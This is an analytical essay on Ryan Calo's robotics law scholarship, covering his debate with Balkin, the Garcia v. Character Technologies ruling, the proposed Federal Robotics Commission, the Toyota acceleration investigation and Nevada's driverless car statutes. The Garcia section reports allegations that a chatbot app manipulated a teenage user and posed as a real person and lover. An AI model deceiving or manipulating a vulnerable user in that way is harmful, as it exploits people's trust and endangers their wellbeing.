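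The substitution effect explains more than social valence because it includes motives as well as reactions. It also suggests why the halfway legal status that Calo predicted would be unstable, since people would claim it or drop it as suited their interests. But its breadth makes it less useful in court. Machines have stood in for people throughout the history of automation, and a judge cannot use the idea to decide when to accept the substitution. Calo at least identifies a rule that might change when he asks about compensating someone who is hurt while rescuing a robot.

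### How Calo's method has moved

Ten years later, in *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025), Calo set out a general procedure for analyzing technology in law. Parts of it resemble Balkin's views. According to Wu's *Book review* (2026), Calo warns that technology only looks inevitable and that its power to shape behavior depends on social circumstances. He also argues that technology hides its makers, and that whenever someone uses it, "someone else not present is participating". Balkin had made nearly the same point about robots and AI systems.

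The method has four steps, in which the scholar defines the technology, envisions how it will affect people, analyzes what it does to the law, and chooses and justifies an intervention. Hendrix (2025) asked Calo about the method in an October interview, *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. Calo gave the example of a Senate staffer whose boss asks what to do about augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. The staffer should first ask what is essential to the technology and what is contingent, and whether the senator is worried about Pokémon Go, the displays in fighter jets or the ghosts in a haunted mansion.

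The second step, which Calo considers the hardest, relies heavily on affordances, meaning what a technology enables people to do. In the third, scholars must state their normative baseline, the standard by which they judge the law's response. They may want to restore the situation before the technology arrived, advance an existing goal such as efficiency, or argue for a new status quo. This repairs a weakness in the 2015 article, whose test for exceptional technologies referred to a balance of values without requiring scholars to name those values.

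Calo's story about Nevada shows why he now stresses contingency. Google asked the state for a law on driverless cars, and legislators wrote one around Google's car. The law's definition applied whenever a computer did something a driver would do. Makers of luxury cars then realized that self-parking and automatic lane correction might require a special license plate and a $10 million bond. Nevada had to repeal the law and start over. The legislators had mistaken one company's version for the whole technology, much as Balkin feared scholars would.

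Calo has still kept the search for essential attributes as part of his first step. Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, finds the framework largely grounded in affordances and would like it to make fuller use of other approaches, such as feminist theory and political economy. Wu suggests reversing the procedure by starting with existing laws to find which attributes of a technology lawmakers have cared about. That would be a way to apply Balkin's view that existing law helps determine which features seem important.

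In the interview, Calo also said that if he embraces any exceptionalism about technology, "it is the perception of its difference and not its actual difference". He was comparing technology in general with other social facts, such as religion and race, not robots with computers, and his point was that people wrongly treat technology as impossible to govern. He was not surrendering to Balkin, although the remark sounds that way, because someone can consistently hold that technology is an ordinary social fact and that robots will upset more legal rules than laptops did. Calo has conceded that a technology's effects depend on society, but not that looking for its distinctive features is a mistake.

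### A chatbot in court

Three disagreements remain: whether it matters that a machine has a body, whether the qualities that challenge law belong to the technology or to its use, and whether robots need law separate from AI. In *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future*, Calo expected that courts would have to decide whether the maker of a home robot is responsible for the apps that run on it, and whether anyone is responsible for behavior that nobody intended. A federal court in Florida faced a related problem in a case about an app that did not involve a robot.

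In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had spent months talking with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She alleged that the company had designed the app to manipulate users, and that the app passed itself off as a real person and even a lover. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case. Among other things, it argued that strict product liability cannot apply to its chatbot because the chatbot is software and not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Calo had discussed this obstacle in his example of the home-printed toothbrush.

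Judge Anne Conway ruled on May 21, 2025 that the app is a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let several claims go forward, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The company had also invoked the First Amendment, but Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free speech group, called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

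The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) counts it as the only substantive ruling in the chatbot-harm cases he could find on federal dockets or the websites of attorneys general as of October 25, 2026. Character.AI's settlements led to dismissals that month. By then the company, which had also struggled to earn revenue, was bankrupt, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. No court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

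Florida has sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Moen also lists suits that other states filed on October 14, 2026. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The allegations have not been proven, and OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

### Does a body matter?

*Garcia* counts against drawing the line at whether a machine has a body. A chatbot that only talks is not a robot under Calo's definition. Yet the mother blamed one for her son's death, and the judge let her sue under product liability law, which courts had mostly confined to tangible goods. Balkin had warned that AI's effects would cross the lines between the physical, the emotional and the economic.

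However, Calo was right about a related point. He had said that courts are quicker to find someone responsible when the harm is physical, and the case concerned a death, not a lost manuscript. Whether the victim was physically harmed may matter more than whether the machine has a body.

A robot's body also makes it harder for its maker to defend a harm as protected expression. It is hard to imagine the maker of a robot arm raising that defense over a crushed hand. A chatbot case, however, could depend on whether the harm came from a defective design or an offensive idea. Conway drew that distinction in principle, but a jury would have to apply it to an app whose design consists largely of how it talks.

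### The technology or its use?

The allegations in *Garcia* fit Balkin's account well. The mother blamed the company for choosing to offer lifelike characters to a 14-year-old boy. She did not argue that chatbots naturally make people fall in love with them. If social valence were simply a quality of the technology, it would be harder to call it a design defect. But the company could only choose how strongly to exploit a tendency that people already had, and Calo had collected the evidence for that tendency.

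The company's defense also resembles the opportunism that Balkin predicted. The company sought constitutional protection for its chatbots' output while denying that it had sold a product. But neither argument depends on emergence. Both concern what kind of thing an app is, whereas Balkin expected companies to argue that nobody could have known what the machine would do.

### Do robots need law separate from AI?

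So far, the evidence favors treating them together. Conway asked whether the app had a defective design, which a court could also ask about a household robot, a car or a toaster. This is roughly what Doctorow would have predicted. But the ruling is preliminary and comes from only one trial judge, and it doesn't show that ordinary product law will work when a case depends on behavior that no one foresaw.

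Calo never strictly separated robotics from AI. His Brookings paper used stock-trading algorithms as examples and called them "market robots". By 2025 he described his research as covering automation "in the form of robotics or artificial intelligence". As his subject broadens, his argument has to rely less on embodiment and more on emergence and social valence.

In 2015 Calo expected only modest progress in AI, but software agents now write programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Robovie experiment needed a hidden human operator, but a chatbot can now keep up a conversation for months. Calo underestimated the technology, but most of his legal argument did not depend on progress being modest. More capable systems make the issues of emergence and social valence more pressing.

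His refusal to discuss machine intent has held up less well. In a footnote to the 2015 article, Calo criticized two scholars, Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for proposing that the law treat software as if it had intentions. He objected that this would sometimes advance the law's goals and sometimes hinder them, and that they had no theory for telling when it would do which. Balkin was more willing to use such a fiction where it helps the law reach the people responsible. The fiction is more natural for an agent that plans a series of steps toward a goal, but Calo's objection still needs an answer, because a court that attributes intent to the software could make it easier for the company to blame the machine.

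## The proposed federal robotics commission and the article's influence

Calo expected robots to change government as well as legal doctrine. He proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in the 2014 Brookings paper. In the 2015 article, he listed the commission as one way robots might change the law, along with looser mens rea and a smaller role for foreseeability. He called the proposal a thought experiment and said he had reached his conclusion "tentatively".

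The commission would start with a handful of engineers and computer scientists alongside experts in law and policy. It would channel federal money into basic robotics research, bring companies, universities and officials together, and advise lawmakers and other agencies, such as the Department of Transportation on driverless cars. It would also file amicus briefs (advice to a court from someone who is not a party to the case) in disputes involving complicated interactions between software and hardware. The commission would make no rules about robots, "at least not in any initial incarnation". In the article, Calo added that it could help develop industry standards and guidance for prosecutors. If the country later chose to manage robots through insurance or registration, the commission could coordinate that.

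### Why Calo wanted a new agency

Different federal agencies oversaw robots in different settings. The Federal Aviation Administration handled drones, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handled driverless cars, and the Food and Drug Administration approved surgical robots. The workplace safety agency had issued directives on industrial robots as early as 1987. Calo complained that these agencies rarely talked to one another, so what one learned did not reach the others. People who discussed driverless cars seldom mentioned drones, although both raise problems of safety, privacy and psychological unease.

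Calo thought this led to avoidable errors. The FAA at first tried to stay out of the debate over drones and privacy, saying its expertise was in safety. Most drone laws borrowed the FAA's definition of an unmanned aircraft, so they did not stop police from using a robot that climbs the side of a building. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, may have moved too fast on surgical robots. When one glitched, the team had to finish by hand and keep the patient under anesthetic longer. The comparison with keyhole surgery had not revealed this problem.

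Calo also wanted the commission to understand how people react to robots. He imagined a driverless car that is better than any human at avoiding a stroller or a shopping cart, but hits the stroller to avoid the cart when it meets both at once. Such cars might save thousands of lives a year, but one headline about the baby's death could still end autonomous driving.

His example of cognitive radio is less convincing. These radios choose their own frequency and power, so they can use a channel while its owner is silent, but they might also interfere with an ambulance crew's communications. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had studied them for ten years without settling the matter. Yet the FCC was already the government's expert on radio. It struggled partly because companies with expensive licenses, and institutions such as the Navy, said the risk of interference was too high. A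 robotics commission could have checked their technical claims, but the FCC would still have had to decide whose interests came first.

### Toyota and the borrowed engineers

The Brookings paper opens with drivers' reports that their Toyotas had sped up on their own. Some people had died. Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between the pedal and the throttle with sensors, a computer and a motor. In February 2010 members of Congress asked NHTSA to study whether the electronics were at fault. NHTSA didn't have the expertise, so it enlisted engineers from NASA.

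They worked on it for ten months. In February 2011, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (release reposted by U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019).

NASA's engineers had been more careful. Their *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) described two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle without leaving an error code. In one, two faults in the pedal sensors would together imitate a driver pressing the pedal. The team found one of these faults in a real car, where a whisker of tin had grown between two contacts and caused a partial short circuit. But the second fault would have had to fall within a precise range of electrical resistance. If such faults were happening on the road, many more cars should have come in for repair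 with error codes from single faults, and the warranty records did not show this.

In the other scenario, the software on the main processor would malfunction without the monitoring system detecting it. The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path to such a failure. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the dangerous incidents, but wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can prove that software this complex has no errors.

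Calo followed LaHood's version. He wrote in the Brookings paper that NASA "was able to clear" the software, and in a footnote to the article that NASA had attributed the problem to human error. But NASA had said that drivers pressing the wrong pedal caused some incidents and that nobody could accurately estimate how many. The government had also identified two mechanical causes, pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them, for which Toyota had recalled nearly eight million vehicles.

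By the time the Brookings paper appeared, a jury had disagreed with LaHood. *Bookout v. Toyota* concerned a 2005 Camry, the model year that NASA had studied most closely. In September 2007 the car sped through an intersection in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The crash seriously injured the driver, 76-year-old Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013 the jury found that electronic defects had caused the crash and that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard" for others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). It was the first jury to accept the electronics theory against Toyota.

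The plaintiffs' main technical witness, the software expert Michael Barr, had closely examined the throttle system's source code and testified that several problems in it could have made the car accelerate. Toyota had won three earlier trials, but the plaintiffs in those had not alleged the defect Barr described. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) reported that the company still denied any defect and settled before the jury could add punitive damages. The jury was split, but Oklahoma required only nine of the twelve jurors to agree.

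The verdict and the NASA study can both be reasonable. NASA looked for proof that the electronics had caused a whole class of incidents, while the jurors had to decide only what had probably caused one crash. A robotics commission probably would not have settled the matter. The government already had the opinion of some of its best engineers, and an amicus brief goes to judges, but it was a jury that had to decide which experts to believe.

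Calo's complaint about expertise has better support in *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 review by a 16-member National Research Council committee. The committee thought NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer the public's questions convincingly without NASA, especially since electronic throttles were simple compared with the systems carmakers were developing. The committee's chair, Louis Lanzerotti, said it was unrealistic to expect NHTSA to hire people with all the specialized knowledge it would need, Claims Journal (2012) reported. Two years before Calo's paper, Lanzerotti suggested a standing advisory committee, which would have addressed much of the same problem without a new agency.

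### Nevada's definition

Nevada was the first state to authorize driverless cars. Its own documents support Calo's account that the first definition was too broad, but they suggest the mistake was smaller than he describes.

While the bill was still before the legislature in 2011, Calo praised Nevada for acting but called the definition "unclear, even circular", according to Techdirt's *Nevada Looking To Proactively Legalize Autonomous Cars*. The enacted version covered vehicles that use artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS to drive themselves with no human intervention, according to a news story excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Nevada state law paves the way for driverless cars*. Justia's *2011 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2011) shows that the law defined artificial intelligence as using computers to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". A car that parks itself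 arguably met both definitions while parking. But the law did not plainly cover every case in which a computer replaces a driver, although Calo's summary in the Brookings paper suggests it did.

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles fixed most of this before the legislature did. Its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), which took effect that March, excluded parking assistance, emergency braking, lane keeping and similar systems from the definition, unless the car could also do all the driving without a person monitoring it. The $10 million bond that Calo mentions in his later account does not match this regulation either. The regulation required companies that wanted to test the cars to post bonds of $1 million to $3 million, depending on the number of cars.

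In 2013 the legislature put a new definition into the statute. Its list of excluded systems, which appears in Justia's *2014 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2014), closely follows the department's list. In a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Bots of the Internet, Reveal Yourselves!*, Calo later said that legislators also had to repeal their definition of artificial intelligence, which he said happened in 2013. But Justia's *2015 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2015) still listed a section defining the term.

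In 2017 the Nevada legislature changed the definition again, replacing the 2013 version with a reference to the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body (Nevada Legislature, *Chapter 482A*). A car now counts as autonomous in Nevada if its designers meant it to operate at level 3, 4 or 5.

Nevada lacked expertise in 2011, as Calo says, but it got what it needed from its own motor vehicle department within nine months, and later from engineers outside government. A federal adviser might have caught the error before the law passed, but the delay seems to have done little harm. Calo's argument is stronger for the country as a whole. According to Stinnesbeck's *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), 21 states and Washington, D.C. had passed laws on autonomous vehicles by November 2017, and these laws varied widely in scope. A central adviser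 could have saved each of them from starting over.

### The precedents

Calo relied heavily on history to support his proposal. In *Why We Need a Federal Agency on Robotics*, a shorter version for Scientific American, he wrote, "It would go against precedent to not have a federal robotics agency." He named agencies for radio, trains, aviation and public health as precedents, but some of this history is wrong.

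Calo dates the Federal Radio Commission to 1926, but Congress created it in the Radio Act of 1927. This small error doesn't hurt his argument. Commercial broadcasting was less than a decade old in 1927, so radio remains his best example of Congress creating an agency early.

Trains are a much worse example. Calo writes that the country formed the Federal Railroad Administration in response to the changes and accidents that trains brought, but Congress created it in 1966, as part of the new Department of Transportation, when American railroads were more than 130 years old. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which dates from 1887 and regulated railroad rates, was the federal body that responded to the railroads' growth. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began in 1946 as the successor to a wartime program against malaria, although Calo traces it to the need to organize vaccination.

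Even with the right dates, these agencies are poor models for what Calo proposed, which would begin as a few experts giving advice. The radio commission issued licenses from the start, and the Interstate Commerce Commission was also a regulator. Calo acknowledges that the Internet never got a federal agency of its own, and he points to the unusual bodies that look after its architecture, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards. The Internet is also a precedent, and it suggests that a transformative technology can manage without a commission.

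### Objections and replies

The most common response Calo met in public was disbelief that anyone would want another federal agency. *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, a post in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that whatever Calo intended, the commissioners would seek bigger budgets and more power over time. It predicted that the commission would end up doing to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power.

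Calo had already said that he did not want an enforcement agency, and that subjecting robots to general enforcement so early would be "highly undesirable". But he also wrote that if robots became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would want "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate them "in earnest". Calo had therefore planned for the commission's growth into a regulator, and his critic was right to expect it.

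The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a regulator from the start. Its history does suggest another problem the post doesn't mention. Congress created it in the 1970s by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Calo's commission would begin by funding robotics and removing obstacles to the industry, so it would have the same conflict if it later became the regulator.

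The companies that the commission oversees might also come to control it, a problem known as capture. Calo concedes that this happens to agencies but says the debate "has little to do with robotics". He dismisses the problem too quickly. A footnote in his own article cites the legal scholar Tim Wu, who called the FCC "among the most useful tools of domination that industry has ever invented", and the FCC grew out of the radio commission, Calo's best precedent. A robotics commission might be especially exposed to capture, since it would recruit from a small industry and depend on that industry for much of its information.

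Calo took more seriously the objection that existing offices could do the commission's work. He agreed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the Congressional Research Service could store knowledge about robots. The White House office had even employed a leading roboticist, Vijay Kumar. But Calo thought that scattering expertise across offices would make less sense as robots became more important, and that it would be awkward for an office that advises Congress, or one that works on standards, to start advising everybody.

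In a footnote, Calo mentioned another possibility, reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its closure weighs against the worry about ever-growing agencies, because a purely advisory body may have few defenders when legislators want to save money.

Frank Tobe, who published a robotics news site, thought Calo had overlooked work already under way. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), he noted that the paper did not mention the National Robotics Initiative, the robotics caucus in Congress or the national roadmap for robotics. He said these efforts were slowly affecting government planning and funding, and that trying to "go it alone" would waste an opportunity for the whole field. His criticism applies most strongly to the proposal that the commission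 fund basic research. It applies less to the commission's other proposed tasks, because a caucus of legislators and a research program can't advise a securities regulator about trading algorithms or write a brief for a court.

Tobe also asked how anyone could regulate robots without first defining them. Calo could reply that an adviser needs a precise definition less than a regulator does, because an adviser's definition doesn't determine who has broken the law. If the commission began to make rules, it would face the same problem of definition that Nevada's legislators did.

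### What came afterward

Congress did consider expert advice on robots, but for one kind at a time. A bill on self-driving cars that the House passed in September 2017 and a similar Senate bill would have created a technical committee on highly automated vehicles, according to Stinnesbeck. Neither became law. Because the committee would have covered only cars, it was closer to Lanzerotti's suggestion than to Calo's.

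Calo later extended his argument from robots to AI. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy: A Primer and Roadmap* (2017) treats the government's lack of expertise as a problem across AI policy. In a March 2026 interview with UW News, he still called for "truly top-notch expertise within government" but did not ask for a commission. He also called for whistleblower protection and access to data for independent researchers, neither of which was in the 2014 proposal. He said researchers who try to get such data often receive a cease-and-desist letter. An agency staffed with engineers would also have trouble if companies withheld the relevant facts.

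In the same interview he defended state AI laws against federal officials who wanted to remove them. He said there was almost no AI regulation to remove. Colorado and Texas had laws on managing risk, and other states had addressed narrower problems such as deepfakes. In his view the president cannot tell state legislatures what to do, and Congress had considered overriding their AI laws and declined. He thought anyone who wanted to sabotage American innovation would cut basic research, drive away foreign talent and remove "non-existent hurdles" to AI.

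In the Brookings paper, Calo complained that states and agencies were handling robots piecemeal, but in 2026 he praised the states as laboratories that try out different laws and learn from one another. These positions are in slight tension, though the two are compatible if the federal government supplies the knowledge and the states write the rules. Nevada's experience could illustrate either position, since the state got its first definition wrong and then corrected it.

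Calo's effect on other people's proposals is harder to establish. The clearest evidence is the debate with Balkin and Doctorow. The We Robot conference began in 2012, three years before the article came out, so it is not evidence of the article's influence.

Other scholars soon proposed agencies too. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) called for one that would certify AI systems as safe, with strict liability for systems that lacked its approval. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) proposed one that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. Like Calo, Scherer and Tutt thought the government needed a specialized body, but they wanted it to have the regulatory powers that he considered premature. The Food and Drug Administration had been a model for such powers long before Calo wrote.

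The law that most closely matches Calo's ideas is again Nevada's. In 2013 the legislature shielded a car's original maker from liability for injuries caused by a defect that someone else introduced while converting the car to drive itself. Two years earlier, Calo had proposed a similar shield for makers of open robots, and he had commented publicly on Nevada's first bill. The similarity may still be a coincidence, because manufacturers could already defend themselves by showing that someone had altered their product, and legislators did not need Calo's article to think of it. The law is also narrower than his proposal. Calo wanted to protect companies that invite strangers to modify their robots, while Nevada's protection for developers of automated driving systems, as amended in 2017, covers only unauthorized modifications.
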